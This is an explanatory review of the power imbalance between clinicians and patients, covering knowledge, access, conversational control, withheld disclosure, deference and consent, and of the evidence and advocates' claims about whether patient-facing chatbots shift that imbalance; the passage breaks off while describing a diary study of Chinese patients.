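# Power Asymmetry Between Clinicians and Patients, and What It Implies for Patient-Facing Chatbots

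## What the imbalance consists of, and which chatbots patients use

Power asymmetry in medicine is the advantage that doctors, nurses and other clinicians have over their patients. Clinicians usually know more about disease, control most of the care patients might want, and largely run the conversation about what to do. Sociologists, economists and medical ethicists have written about this imbalance for decades because it affects whom patients trust, what they are willing to say and how freely they agree to treatment. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, patients have also been able to ask a chatbot about their health. A patient-facing chatbot is a conversational AI system that patients themselves use for their health, and there is no agreement yet on how such systems affect the imbalance.

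### Three sources of power

*Six 'biases' against patients and carers in evidence-based medicine* (Greenhalgh, Snow and colleagues, 2015) lists the advantages that a doctor brings to a consultation, from social status and familiarity with the health system to the choice of words in the medical record. Its five authors are all researchers who have also been patients or carers. Most of the advantages fall under knowledge, control of access or control of the conversation. The distinction matters because a chatbot affects the three very unequally.

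Part of the power asymmetry between clinicians and patients is an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows more than the other. Suppose a warehouse worker whose lower back has hurt for six weeks has ten minutes with a general practitioner. The doctor knows that most back pain of this kind settles without treatment, and knows the few symptoms, such as numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine, that would call for urgent surgery. The worker knows how the pain feels and what the job demands, but not which of those facts matter.

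Clinicians also control access to things the worker may want, such as a scan, a stronger painkiller, an appointment with a specialist or a sick note for the employer. In most health systems these need a clinician's signature, however well the worker can argue for them. The doctor also writes the record, which the next doctor may read before meeting the worker.

The doctor also has more control over the conversation. The doctor asks the first question, decides which answers to pursue and ends the ten-minute appointment. If the worker mentions sleeping badly and the doctor does not take it up, the subject is dropped. When the worker says "It feels as if something is about to snap", the doctor records "mechanical low back pain". Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that the doctor can also ask a patient to undress or a relative to leave the room.

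Clinicians usually have all of these advantages at once, but not always. Greenhalgh and colleagues discuss a qualitative study of people with type 1 diabetes, some of whom understood their own condition better than the doctors treating them. The specialists supported "participatory decision making" in principle, but they often discounted what patients knew from experience and withheld resources that would have let them make informed choices. Some patients learned to hide their expertise. A small interview study cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a patient can know more than the doctor and still have less power in the consultation, so better information alone does not always make the relationship equal. Greenhalgh and colleagues recommend longer appointments, advocates, home visits and written lists of concerns, nearly all of which are ways to improve the conversation between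 patient and clinician. They also do not treat equal power as the obvious goal, because sick people often want a trained person to look after them and make decisions.

### Why patients cannot check what they receive

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, Arrow (1963) argued that the market for medical care differs from the competitive markets of economic theory because of uncertainty, both about who will fall ill and about whether treatment will work. Under uncertainty, knowledge becomes something that people buy and sell, and what a patient buys from a physician is largely knowledge. A patient who could say what that knowledge was worth would already have it, so this information asymmetry prevents patients from shopping for a diagnosis as they would for ordinary goods. Arrow argued that where a market fails in this way, other institutions tend to develop and partly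 fill the gap, and he explained many of medicine's special customs as examples. According to *Uncertain Times* (2003), a later volume on the essay, Arrow held that trust and morals help to balance the relationship between provider and patient.

Ten years later, Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, named such services credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality or necessity even after receiving them. They added this category to an existing classification of goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives everyday examples of the other categories: buyers know what petrol is before they buy it, inspect clothes in the shop, and find out about a wine by drinking it. With a credence good, even using it doesn't tell the buyer whether it was needed. In an example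 from *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a patient whose surgeon has removed a healthy appendix feels just as well as one who needed the operation. Similarly, new brake shoes work whether or not the old ones had worn out.

The worker with the bad back is in the same position. If the doctor orders a scan and the pain fades a month later, the worker cannot tell whether the scan contributed anything. If the doctor refuses the scan and the pain fades anyway, the worker cannot tell whether the refusal was good judgement or only meant to save money. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers can still worry, after paying the bill, that the service was unnecessary or that the expert never performed it.

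A chatbot can narrow the gap by telling the worker, before the appointment, what clinical guidelines recommend about scans for back pain. Chen, Li and colleagues, economists who tested a chatbot on outpatients at a Chinese hospital, make this point in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), but they warn that the information also carries the priorities of the chatbot's developer, for instance through guardrails, the limits that developers build into its behaviour. A patient who cannot check the doctor's advice is not much better placed to check the chatbot's, so the chatbot's advice is also in large part a credence good.

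### Choice and consent

Shared decision-making is one of medicine's two established answers to the imbalance. Clinician and patient choose together, using medical evidence and the patient's own preferences. The doctor might set out exercise, painkillers and an injection, with the odds for each, and the worker might say that being able to lift again by the end of the month matters more than being free of pain. Greenhalgh and colleagues approve of the practice but think it covers less than its advocates suppose. The clinician usually decides which options to offer. Patients choose for reasons that the odds don't capture, such as family plans or ideas about what a good parent does. People with a long-term illness make the overwhelming majority of decisions about it at home, with relatives and friends and no clinician present. They can turn to a chatbot for those decisions more readily than during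 a consultation.

Informed consent is agreement to care by a patient who understands it and is free to refuse. Either condition can fail without the other. The worker may feel free to decline an injection but have no idea what it can and cannot do, or may understand the injection but accept it only for fear of losing the sick note. Freedom to refuse is most limited in psychiatry, where, as Greenhalgh and colleagues note, a doctor acting with other professionals can declare that a patient lacks mental capacity, detain that patient and impose treatment. A chatbot can help patients understand their care, but it is less clear how it could make them freer to refuse, since the clinician controls most of what makes refusing hard.

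### How a chatbot answers, and who runs it

Modern chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text. The model splits the user's message into short pieces called tokens and calculates how likely each available token is to come next. It adds a likely one to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in books, papers and web pages, and a training program adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. The developer then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it behaves like an assistant, with whatever caution about drugs or diagnoses the developer wants. Many current chatbots also search the web, read documents that the user supplies or work through a problem in writing before they reply.

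The model depends on the information it is given. It cannot press on the worker's spine, and if the worker doesn't mention the numbness, the symptom may never come up unless the chatbot asks. Patients also can't judge an answer's accuracy by its fluency, because the model produces right and wrong answers by the same procedure.

Who operates the chatbot matters as much as how it works. Technology companies offer consumer chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, directly to the public. The user pays a subscription or nothing, the company holds the conversation, and ordinarily no clinician reads it unless the patient shares it. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), adults in the United States can now connect their medical records to the chatbot. The company says that it does not train its foundation models on those records, or on conversations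 that draw on them, and does not use them to target advertising. Whether it can train on health conversations without connected data depends on the user's settings. OpenAI describes the product as "supporting, not replacing" professional care.

A provider-run chatbot comes from a hospital, clinic or insurer, which pays for it and can see the conversation. The organisation's clinicians may or may not read what the patient wrote. One example is Health AI from One Medical, Amazon's chain of primary care clinics. It answers questions, books appointments and manages medications, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights*. Booking and medication fall under control of access, which a provider can loosen through its chatbot but a technology company mostly cannot on its own. Other provider-run systems mainly help staff. Chen and colleagues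 mention one that helps nurses at an outpatient reception desk, and another that takes the patient's history, suggests preliminary diagnoses and orders tests before a specialist appointment.

The two kinds of chatbot are becoming harder to tell apart. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' experiment reached patients at a hospital but served as their source of information, and ChatGPT now reads records from American hospital systems. For now, most users rely on general chatbots rather than on those of providers or insurers, according to a survey by the research firm Rock Health, reported in Particle.news' news digest *One-Third of U.S. Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

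### How many patients use them, and why

The best independent figures come from KFF, an American health policy research organisation. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. In May, 29% of a separate sample said they used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026).

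Most users in the March poll, 65%, gave speed as a major reason for using a chatbot. Another 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% felt more comfortable asking in private, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and the lack of a regular provider or an appointment for 18%. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that both reasons were more common among users with household incomes below $40,000, at 32% for cost and 25% for access. These percentages are rough because the poll reached only 458 users of any income, with a margin of error of six points, and the low-income group is a fraction of that.

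In the May poll, about three in ten people across income groups used AI for health at least monthly, with slightly higher use among the better-off. Income seems to affect why people ask more than whether they ask. Some low-income users, though, have no consultation that a chatbot could improve or disturb. Of all those who had asked about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor, and neither did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health.

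The developers' own numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from the roughly 230 million that Chen and colleagues cite from an earlier company statement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports the company's estimate for October of over 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare in the United States alone. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that Microsoft handles more than 50 million health questions a day, but that total includes its search engine, Bing.

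Not all of these questions come from patients. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, used software to classify over 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. About 41% were requests for general information, 12% were research or coursework and 10% were medical paperwork. In just under one in five, people asked about their own or a relative's symptoms, test results or conditions. The researchers reasonably think this is an undercount, since someone who asks how a particular drug works may well be about to take it.

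The timing of health conversations is slightly weaker evidence than the companies suggest. OpenAI found that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Healthcare Dive. But a clinic that opens forty hours a week is closed for nearly two thirds of most people's waking hours, so steady use through the day would give almost the same figure. The Copilot data are better evidence because they show that the mix of questions changes with the time of day. At night, questions about symptoms make up a larger share, and emotional wellbeing rises to 5.2% of health conversations, from 3.4% in the morning.

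Views differ on how chatbots affect the clinician's advantage over patients. One view is that chatbots strengthen patients by giving them some of the knowledge and preparation that only clinicians used to offer. Another is that the clinician's authority protects patients, so a tool that makes them rely less on a trained and accountable person may leave them worse off. A third is that the authority clinicians lose passes to the companies and institutions behind the chatbots, and patients gain little of it.

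## How the imbalance affects trust, disclosure and consent in ordinary care

All three views rest on assumptions about how patients behave without a chatbot. A chatbot could help a great deal if patients keep quiet in the consultation mainly because they lack information, but information alone will do less if they keep quiet because they fear how the doctor will react. Researchers have studied ordinary consultations for about four decades through surveys, recordings, interviews and a few experiments, and nearly all of this work predates ChatGPT.

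### What patients keep from their clinicians

Disclosure means a patient telling a clinician something relevant to care. The broadest evidence on how often patients withhold such information comes from Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*. They surveyed 4,510 US adults online in 2015, in two groups. One group, with an average age of 36, came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The other came from a commercial web panel, and everyone in it was 50 or over. Respondents said whether they had "ever avoided telling a health care provider" each of seven kinds of information. In the Mechanical Turk group, 81.1% had withheld at least one kind, compared with 61.4% in the older group.

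Patients most often hid that they disagreed with a recommendation or had not understood instructions. In the Mechanical Turk group, 45.7% had concealed disagreement and 31.8% had concealed not understanding. Among the over-50s, the figures were 31.4% and 24.3%. Between a fifth and a quarter of each group had not mentioned an unhealthy diet, and about as many had not mentioned that they didn't exercise. Concealment about medicines was somewhat less common but can be more dangerous. Around one in five had not said that they took a prescription differently from the instructions, and 13.9% of the Mechanical Turk group and 8.8% of the over-50s had not mentioned taking someone else's prescription. If the warehouse worker with back pain has been using a brother's leftover tablets and doesn't say so, the doctor may prescribe something that is unsafe to combine with them.

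Participants ticked all the reasons that applied to each kind of information they had withheld. The table shows how often they chose each of the main reasons, as a percentage of the kinds of information withheld.

| Reason for not telling the clinician | Mechanical Turk group | Over-50s |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want a judgement or a lecture | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Did not want to hear how harmful the behaviour is | 75.7% | 61.1% |
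| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Did not want to seem a difficult patient | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Did not want to take up more of the clinician's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Did not think it mattered | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Did not want to seem stupid | 37.6% | 30.6% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |

Most of these reasons concern the clinician's opinion of the patient, but the concern about the record is about who might read the information later. Fear of a lecture, in the top row, helps to explain why patients stay silent about habits such as diet. It cannot explain why they hid disagreement or confusion, the two things they hid most, because Levy and colleagues did not offer it as a reason for those. Participants may also have worked out their reasons afterwards, as the researchers acknowledge.

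The headline figures count anyone who has ever withheld information from a clinician, so they don't show how often this happens per appointment. Someone who once failed to mention a month without exercise counts the same as someone who conceals a drug at every visit. It is also puzzling that fewer people over 50 reported withholding something, since they have had more appointments at which to do so. They may have forgotten, they may be less willing to admit it, or the two panels may attract different kinds of people.

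Both groups were nonprobability samples of people who had signed themselves up, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole population. Levy and colleagues think the true rates are, if anything, higher, because people who mislead their doctors may also underreport it in a survey. They also found that people in worse health were somewhat more likely to have withheld something, and they worry that those who most need good care are undermining it. That may be so, but sicker people also see clinicians more often and so have more chances to withhold something.

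### Why patients rarely disagree out loud

In *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, Adams, Elwyn and colleagues (2012) examined why patients hide disagreement. They asked 1,340 patients over 40 to imagine a decision about treating heart disease in which the best option depended on the patient's own preferences. About 93% said they would ask the doctor questions and 94% said they would discuss their preferences, but only 14% said they would speak up if they disagreed with the doctor's recommendation.

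Most respondents (79%) felt able to disagree with their doctor, but only 14% thought that disagreeing was socially acceptable, and only 15% expected it to do any good. Among those who would stay silent, 52% worried that speaking up might get in the way of the care they wanted, 47% feared that the doctor would see them as difficult, and 40% thought it would damage the relationship. The most common worry was therefore about the clinician's control over access to care, and knowing more about heart disease would not necessarily remove that worry.

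The 14% figure is probably too low. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted any average below five as a no, so those counted as unwilling to disagree include people who were undecided. The study also used a convenience sample and a hypothetical decision. Still, the gap between willingness to ask questions and willingness to disagree is too wide for the scoring alone to explain. Age, race, education and income did not predict who would stay silent. The only significant predictor was whether patients preferred to make their own medical decisions, and those who did were twice as likely to say they would speak up.

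*Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles* (Frosch, May and colleagues, 2012) reports on six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Participants said they wanted to share decisions with their physicians, but even affluent and well-educated people felt they had to defer. Some described physicians as authoritarian. The researchers, quoted on the blog Health Populi, explained that patients knew they might need the same doctor again, felt dependent on that doctor's good will, and so settled into "deference to authority instead of genuine partnership". A sample of 48 people from one prosperous region can't show how common this is, but it makes it hard to attribute deference to poor education.

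The widest survey of the subject is *Knowledge is not power for patients* (Joseph-Williams, Elwyn and Edwards, 2014), a systematic review of 44 studies in which patients described what helped or hindered shared decision-making. Some obstacles lay in how health systems are organised, and others in what happened during the conversation. Patients' knowledge and the imbalance of power between doctor and patient came up most often. The review concludes that patients need both knowledge and power to take part, and that power is harder to get. It also finds that many patients leave decisions to the doctor because they feel unable to join in, not because they don't want to.

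A review of this kind sorts what patients say into themes, so it can identify obstacles but cannot measure how much each one matters. Its findings are also consistent with some patients wanting the doctor to decide. In the heart disease survey, 19% thought the physician should be mostly responsible for the decision, 11% thought they themselves should be, and almost 70% wanted an equal share. A preference for the doctor to decide can therefore explain some patients' silence, but far more patients stay silent than have that preference.

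### Who runs the conversation

Recordings of consultations give a more mixed picture than surveys, which depend on what patients remember or imagine. In the most famous recording study, Beckman and Frankel found in 1984 that doctors interrupted patients after an average of 18 seconds. The study covered only 74 visits to one inner-city practice, and 81% of those visits were with residents, doctors still in training.

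Beckman later joined a larger study of experienced doctors, *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Marvel, Epstein and colleagues, 1999), which analysed 264 visits to 29 family physicians in the United States and Canada. At 75% of visits, the physician asked what concerns had brought the patient in, but patients finished their answer at only 28% of visits. Physicians who redirected the conversation did so after 23 seconds on average. Patients who finished needed only about six seconds more, and their appointments were no longer than the others.

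When the doctor never asked for the patient's concerns, patients raised a new one late in the appointment 35% of the time, against 15% when the doctor did ask. The worker might mention the numbness around the groin only on the way out, when the ten minutes are over. Doctors with extra training in communication let patients finish about twice as often as other doctors, so at least some of the interrupting may be due to habit rather than lack of time.

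The most widely quoted recent figures are less solid than they look. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) analysed 112 recordings from trials of decision aids, most of them made in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Clinicians asked about the patient's agenda in 36% of visits, and more often in primary care (49%) than in specialist clinics (20%), where a referral letter may already have given the reason for the visit. In 27 of the 40 visits where clinicians asked, they interrupted the answer after a median of 11 seconds, while patients who were not interrupted finished in a median of 6 seconds.

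Mohammed and Yeung (2019) objected that these numbers contradict each other. If patients typically need six seconds, most should have said what they wanted before an interruption at 11. The interrupted and uninterrupted patients probably differed to begin with. Someone with little to say finishes before the doctor has a chance to interrupt, and Singh Ospina and colleagues suggest that many of the completed answers came from patients who said they had no concerns. They also cite earlier research in which patients who could talk freely took 92 seconds on average. The six-second figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a patient with a complicated problem needs.

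Studies also differ in what they count as an interruption. Singh Ospina and colleagues included a doctor saying "tell me more about this pain" before the patient had finished. *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice* (Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2022) separated cooperative interruptions, such as requests for clarification, from intrusive ones, such as changes of subject. Of 2,405 interruptions in 84 Dutch primary care consultations, 83% were cooperative. Patients interrupted more than doctors did and made 59% of the intrusive interruptions. Doctors made the first interruption in a little over half of the consultations, after 36 seconds on average, and nearly nine in ten of these first interruptions were cooperative.

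These results suggest that the old picture of the doctor who cuts patients off is exaggerated, at least for Dutch primary care. But a doctor can also take control politely, without talking over the patient, by asking a closed question about the first symptom mentioned, and the patient may never get to the others. The completion rates and late concerns in the North American recordings are therefore better evidence of control than the number of seconds. Plug and colleagues also found that intrusive interruptions were more likely once the talk had turned to diagnosis and treatment, which is when patients have to voice any disagreement. In that part of the visit, doctors made almost as many of these interruptions as patients did.

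### What patients understand when they consent

Researchers have studied whether patients understand what they agree to much more than whether they feel free to refuse. Most of this research comes from clinical trials, where investigators must obtain written consent and have a reason to check that participants understand.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested what trial participants had understood. In most of them, participants knew that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw. Far fewer understood the risks, the side effects or that chance would decide which treatment they received. In one American study of 50 cancer patients, 90% knew that they could withdraw, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that the trial carried additional risks. A larger meta-analysis, *Participants' understanding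 of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, found the same pattern with somewhat better results: about 76% of participants understood that they were free to withdraw, and 55% could name at least one risk.

Patients also often overestimate their own understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina in which about half rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on a test. *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?* (2021) reports a similar gap in ordinary care. In a survey at a cancer centre, patients mostly felt well informed, yet many could not correctly state the aim of their treatment or their diagnosis, which some gave only as "cancer".

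It is unclear how far the trial results apply to routine care. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect understanding to be no better there and possibly worse, because doctors who recruit for trials probably explain things more carefully. That is plausible, but trials also require patients to understand placebos and random allocation, which are harder ideas than the removal of a gallbladder. An earlier review they cite, which covered consent to surgery as well as to trials, found that about half of participants fully understood. All but one of the 14 studies asked people to recall what they had read, in one case up to five years later, so some of the wrong answers reflect forgetting. Patients who understood the risks when they consented gave informed consent, even if they later forgot the details.

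### Whether patients feel able to refuse

Trial participants understand their freedom to refuse better than almost anything else on the consent form, but the evidence on whether they feel able to use it is thin and mostly qualitative. A few of the trial studies touch on this. In one, 10% of participants thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out, and in another, 10% said they had been afraid to ask questions.

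Interviews with surgical patients give more direct evidence. *Why do women consent to surgery* (Dixon-Woods, Williams and colleagues, 2006) reports interviews with 25 British women who had signed consent forms for operations in obstetrics and gynaecology. Nine had been ambivalent about the operation or opposed to it. When staff presented the form, the women rarely did anything except sign it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that patients lose the capacity to act as they become caught up in the hospital's structures. By the time patients see the form, they may already have accepted admission and a place on the operating list, so refusing means stopping a process that other people have started.

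Nine women out of 25 cannot be used to estimate a rate, and some obstetric operations leave little time to deliberate. But the interviews show that a hospital can hold a valid-looking signature from a woman who did not want the operation. A clearer form would not have solved the problem for a woman who already understood what she was signing. Asking her whether she wanted to go ahead, before giving her the form, might have helped.

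### What happens when patients know more

Better information may change the care patients get even when it does not make them freer. *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse* (Currie et al., 2011) is a rare experimental test of this, set in China, where doctors prescribed antibiotics heavily. Pairs of simulated patients visited the same physicians with identical flu-like complaints. One of each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, while the other only described the symptoms. Since the physician and the complaint were the same, any consistent difference in treatment must come from the question.

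The patients whose question showed knowledge received fewer antibiotics and had smaller drug bills, and physicians told them more about side effects. The question improved their treatment, but it also made the physicians less courteous to them. This fits what Greenhalgh and colleagues report about people with diabetes, some of whom concealed their expertise so that professionals would not become "patronizing or angry". The simulated patients could tolerate some rudeness because they never had to return. A person with a long illness who depends on the same clinic for years might decide that the question is not worth asking.

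The result also depends on why the physicians were overprescribing. In a follow-up experiment, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), Currie, Lin and Meng tried to separate physicians' financial incentives from patients' demand, and found that the incentives were the main cause, at least for young and healthy patients. Overselling is a typical problem with credence goods, whose buyers usually can't judge what they need, and selling unnecessary antibiotics is riskier when the patient seems able to judge. The same question from a patient would probably have less effect where doctors gain nothing from prescribing.

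In Sweden, doctors and their close relatives have more access to medical expertise than other people, but their care follows prescription drug guidelines less often. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used national records to compare doctors and their partners, parents and children with everyone else. It covered 63 official guidelines, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain antidepressants in pregnancy. After adjustment for income, education and demographic differences, care matched the guidelines 50.6% of the time for people with this access to expertise and 54.4% for those without it. This suggests that ignorance and poor communication are not the main reasons why care departs from guidelines.

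Finkelstein and colleagues could see which drugs people bought, but not which prescriptions went unfilled, and purchases depend on the prescriber as well as the patient. Their measure therefore doesn't capture adherence in the usual sense of following one's own clinician's advice. A doctor's daughter whose care departs from a guideline may be doing what her physician suggested, perhaps after a more equal discussion than most patients get.

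The gap in adherence was generally larger where the evidence behind a guideline was weaker, although it persisted for well-supported guidelines. It was largest for antibiotics, where the guidelines serve public health more than the individual patient. Finkelstein and colleagues infer that expertise gives people the information or confidence to disregard guidelines that do not seem to be in their interest. Easier access to drugs cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was similar for guidelines to take a drug and guidelines to avoid one.

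It is unclear whether the insiders were better off. They may have known when a general rule did not fit their case, or they may have been overconfident. Finkelstein and colleagues cite other research in which doctors harmed patients by departing from prescribing guidelines, so overconfidence is a real possibility.

The Chinese and Swedish results on antibiotics seem inconsistent because they involve different kinds of knowledge. In China, the simulated patients knew one fact, that antibiotics are often unnecessary, and it pushed prescribing towards the guidelines. The Swedish families had general expertise, which made them more independent of the standard advice because they could use it to pursue whatever they wanted, including a drug that the guidelines would hold back for the public good. The effect of knowledge therefore depends on what patients learn, how much they learn and what they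 want from the doctor.

### Trust and deference

A patient who trusts the advice and a patient who merely defers to it look the same to the doctor, since both nod, sign the form and leave. Trust can rest on evidence. The doctor may have explained the reasoning, have no financial stake in the treatment, have been right before about how long recovery would take, or have reached the same conclusion as an independent colleague. Such evidence gives the patient some reason to believe the advice, though it doesn't let them check it directly. A patient who defers accepts the recommendation because of who gives it, without weighing the reasons.

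Trust that rests on evidence should weaken as the evidence worsens, for example when a patient learns that the clinic profits from the recommended drug, but deference continues regardless. Deference can still be reasonable, because somebody in severe pain may have neither the strength nor the time to examine reasons, and a medical licence is some assurance of competence. However, the doctor holds the same licence whether the advice is good or bad, so a patient who relies on the licence alone cannot tell when the advice is bad. If such a patient relies on the doctor more than the doctor's accuracy warrants, that is overtrust.

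British research reported in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, suggests that satisfaction surveys may fail to expose poor communication. *Valid consent in the acute hospital setting* (2024) found that 50 of 52 hospital patients were satisfied that they had made an informed decision, yet about a quarter were dissatisfied with what they had heard about the treatment options, including the alternatives to the one proposed. It is hard to see how patients could have made an informed choice without knowing the alternatives, but most of the dissatisfied patients evidently felt that they had.

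What patients hide is a better sign of deference. Up to 46% of the people in Levy and colleagues' surveys had at some time disagreed with a recommendation without saying so, and their clinicians presumably took at least some of that silence for agreement. Adams and colleagues suggest that unspoken disagreement may go with poor adherence outside the clinic, and Greenhalgh and colleagues make a similar point about patients who ignore plans they appeared to accept. The worker may agree to six weeks of exercises, doubt that they will help, and never start. Greenhalgh and colleagues argue that a strong relationship between clinician and patient makes an agreed plan more likely and makes patients more comfortable carrying out their part.

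If patients begin to question their doctors more, because of a chatbot or for any other reason, that alone does not show that their trust has fallen. Some disagreed all along but had never said so.

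## The case that chatbots strengthen the patient's position

The hope that technology will help patients speak up is older than chatbots. In 2002 Tom Ferguson, a family physician who encouraged patients to use the internet, predicted that online support networks would grow into systems that let patients "direct and control an ever-growing portion of their own medical care". People who use the internet this way became known as e-patients, and a movement of patients, caregivers and sympathetic doctors formed around the idea. *From E-Patients to AI Patients* (Woods et al., 2025), an editorial in the *Journal of Participatory Medicine*, argues that language models take the same behaviour further. It says that e-patients are better prepared, feel more in control and achieve better outcomes, but the study it cites for this is about patient activation, meaning people's knowledge, skill and confidence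 in managing their health, and not about internet use.

A related movement, OpenNotes, campaigns for patients to be able to read what clinicians write about them. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act now gives patients free electronic access to their records, but many notes are hard for a layperson to follow. Chethan Sarabu of OpenNotes told Healthcare IT News, in *AI is transforming patient engagement and experience*, that language models are "enabling a new level of patient empowerment" by explaining notes and helping with insurance claims. The research behind this is still limited. In *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes* (2025), Salmi, Lewis and colleagues put patients' questions about a visit note to three chatbots. OpenNotes' guide for patients, *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)*, describes a proof-of-concept study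 in which answers were more accurate when the user asked the model to respond as a doctor.

Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate who blogs as e-Patient Dave, launched the hashtag #PatientsUseAI in *New hashtag* (2024) after fellow advocate Grace Cordovano remarked that patients are "end users of AI". Later that year, in *Patients use genAI to explore OUR questions. That's autonomy* (2024), he called the technology "a true turning point in patient power". He takes his idea of empowerment from the World Bank's work with women in villages and cities, in which removing constraints on people lets them use abilities they already had. He adds that this is "not about ditching doctors", and that everyone he knows in the movement still sees them.

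### How a chatbot is supposed to help

If empowerment means removing constraints, the case for chatbots depends on which ones they remove. One is time. The warehouse worker with back pain has ten minutes with the doctor but can question a chatbot all evening, ask for a simpler explanation, or ask in another language. Another is embarrassment. Levy and colleagues found that many patients hide from clinicians that they have not understood instructions. Patients don't need to hide this from a chatbot, because they can ask the same question a fourth time without annoying anyone.

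A chatbot can also help the worker prepare. The worker can give it a rambling account of the past six weeks, and it can ask when the pain began and whether there is any numbness, put the answers in order and suggest questions for the doctor. The worker can then raise the numbness at the start of the appointment instead of on the way out. Afterwards, the worker can compare the doctor's recommendation with clinical guidelines and decide whether to query it. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), written by patient advocates, computer scientists and physicians, describes this as a shift in which information now also flows from patients to doctors. It calls language models "a powerful corrective to power and knowledge imbalances".

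Hugo Campos also wrote a commentary with Liz Salmi, who led the study of visit notes. *Critical AI Health Literacy as Liberation Technology* (National Academy of Medicine, 2025) describes how Salmi got her own treatment changed. She had taken ropinirole for restless legs syndrome since 2019, and by 2024 it was making her symptoms worse. An online patient group told her about 2021 guidelines that no longer recommended this type of drug as the first choice. Her primary care doctor didn't know about them, so Salmi had a chatbot condense the guidelines and the supporting studies into one page, which she sent to the doctor with a note that no reply was needed. The doctor checked the guidelines and agreed to taper the drug, and two months later Salmi was sleeping better.

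The chatbot played a modest part. Other patients supplied the crucial fact, and the change depended on a doctor willing to read the page and write a different prescription. But a busy doctor is more likely to read one page than a stack of papers, so the chatbot probably made it easier for Salmi to be heard.

Campos, who has an inherited heart disease, had his own dispute with a health system. Its new supplier contracts no longer covered the make of implanted defibrillator that had served him well for 18 years. He used several chatbots to compare devices and draft an appeal. Campos and Salmi write that this moved the decision towards his preferences, but they don't say which device he received. A chatbot can make it much less work for a patient to challenge the people who approve devices.

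A third story, in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, is less convincing. Campos's elderly father had a severe itchy rash and faced a wait of months to see a dermatologist. Campos gave several chatbots photographs, test results and clinical notes, and they suggested a link with his father's kidney disease. He drew up a plan of diet changes, moisturiser, cooler showers and steroid cream, checked it by searching online and emailing medical professionals, and had the chatbots translate it into Portuguese for his father. The rash improved within ten days and had mostly gone by the time of the appointment. Campos and colleagues say that this made the patient and clinician more equal partners. But the dermatologist played no part until the problem was nearly over, and the rash might have faded anyway. The episode is better evidence that a capable relative can manage for a while without a specialist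 than that a chatbot makes patients and clinicians more equal.

*Generative AI as Third Agent* pictures patient, clinician and language model as the corners of a triangle. The model's accuracy and the users' skill affect every side, while trust and the old imbalances of power still affect the side between patient and clinician. The paper calls the model a facilitator if it helps the two people talk to each other better, and an interrupter if it replaces their conversation. One of its examples of interruption is a patient who diagnoses a skin condition from smartphone photos without consulting a professional. The rash case comes close to that, although Campos did write to professionals.

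The advocates acknowledge many of the risks. Woods and colleagues think that critics exaggerated the dangers of the internet for patients, but that people may now be underestimating those of AI. Campos and Salmi warn that patients may mistake a confident answer for a true one, and want them to learn to cross-check answers and look for bias. They also concede that helping individuals cannot by itself fix structural inequities. Their success stories come from people who campaign for this use of chatbots and are unusually good at it, so less practised patients may not get similar results.

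### What patients wrote in their diaries

*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at ordinary use. It followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. Participants had a current health problem, expected several appointments in the coming month and had already used language models for health. They could use any model, and most chose Doubao, a popular general chatbot. Each day they filled in a questionnaire about what they had asked, what any clinician had said and how they had dealt with conflicting advice. The researchers did not correct the chatbots' answers, and they interviewed every participant at the end. Of the 587 diary entries about a consultation, 478 involved only chatbots, 80 involved both chatbots and clinicians, and 29 involved only clinicians.

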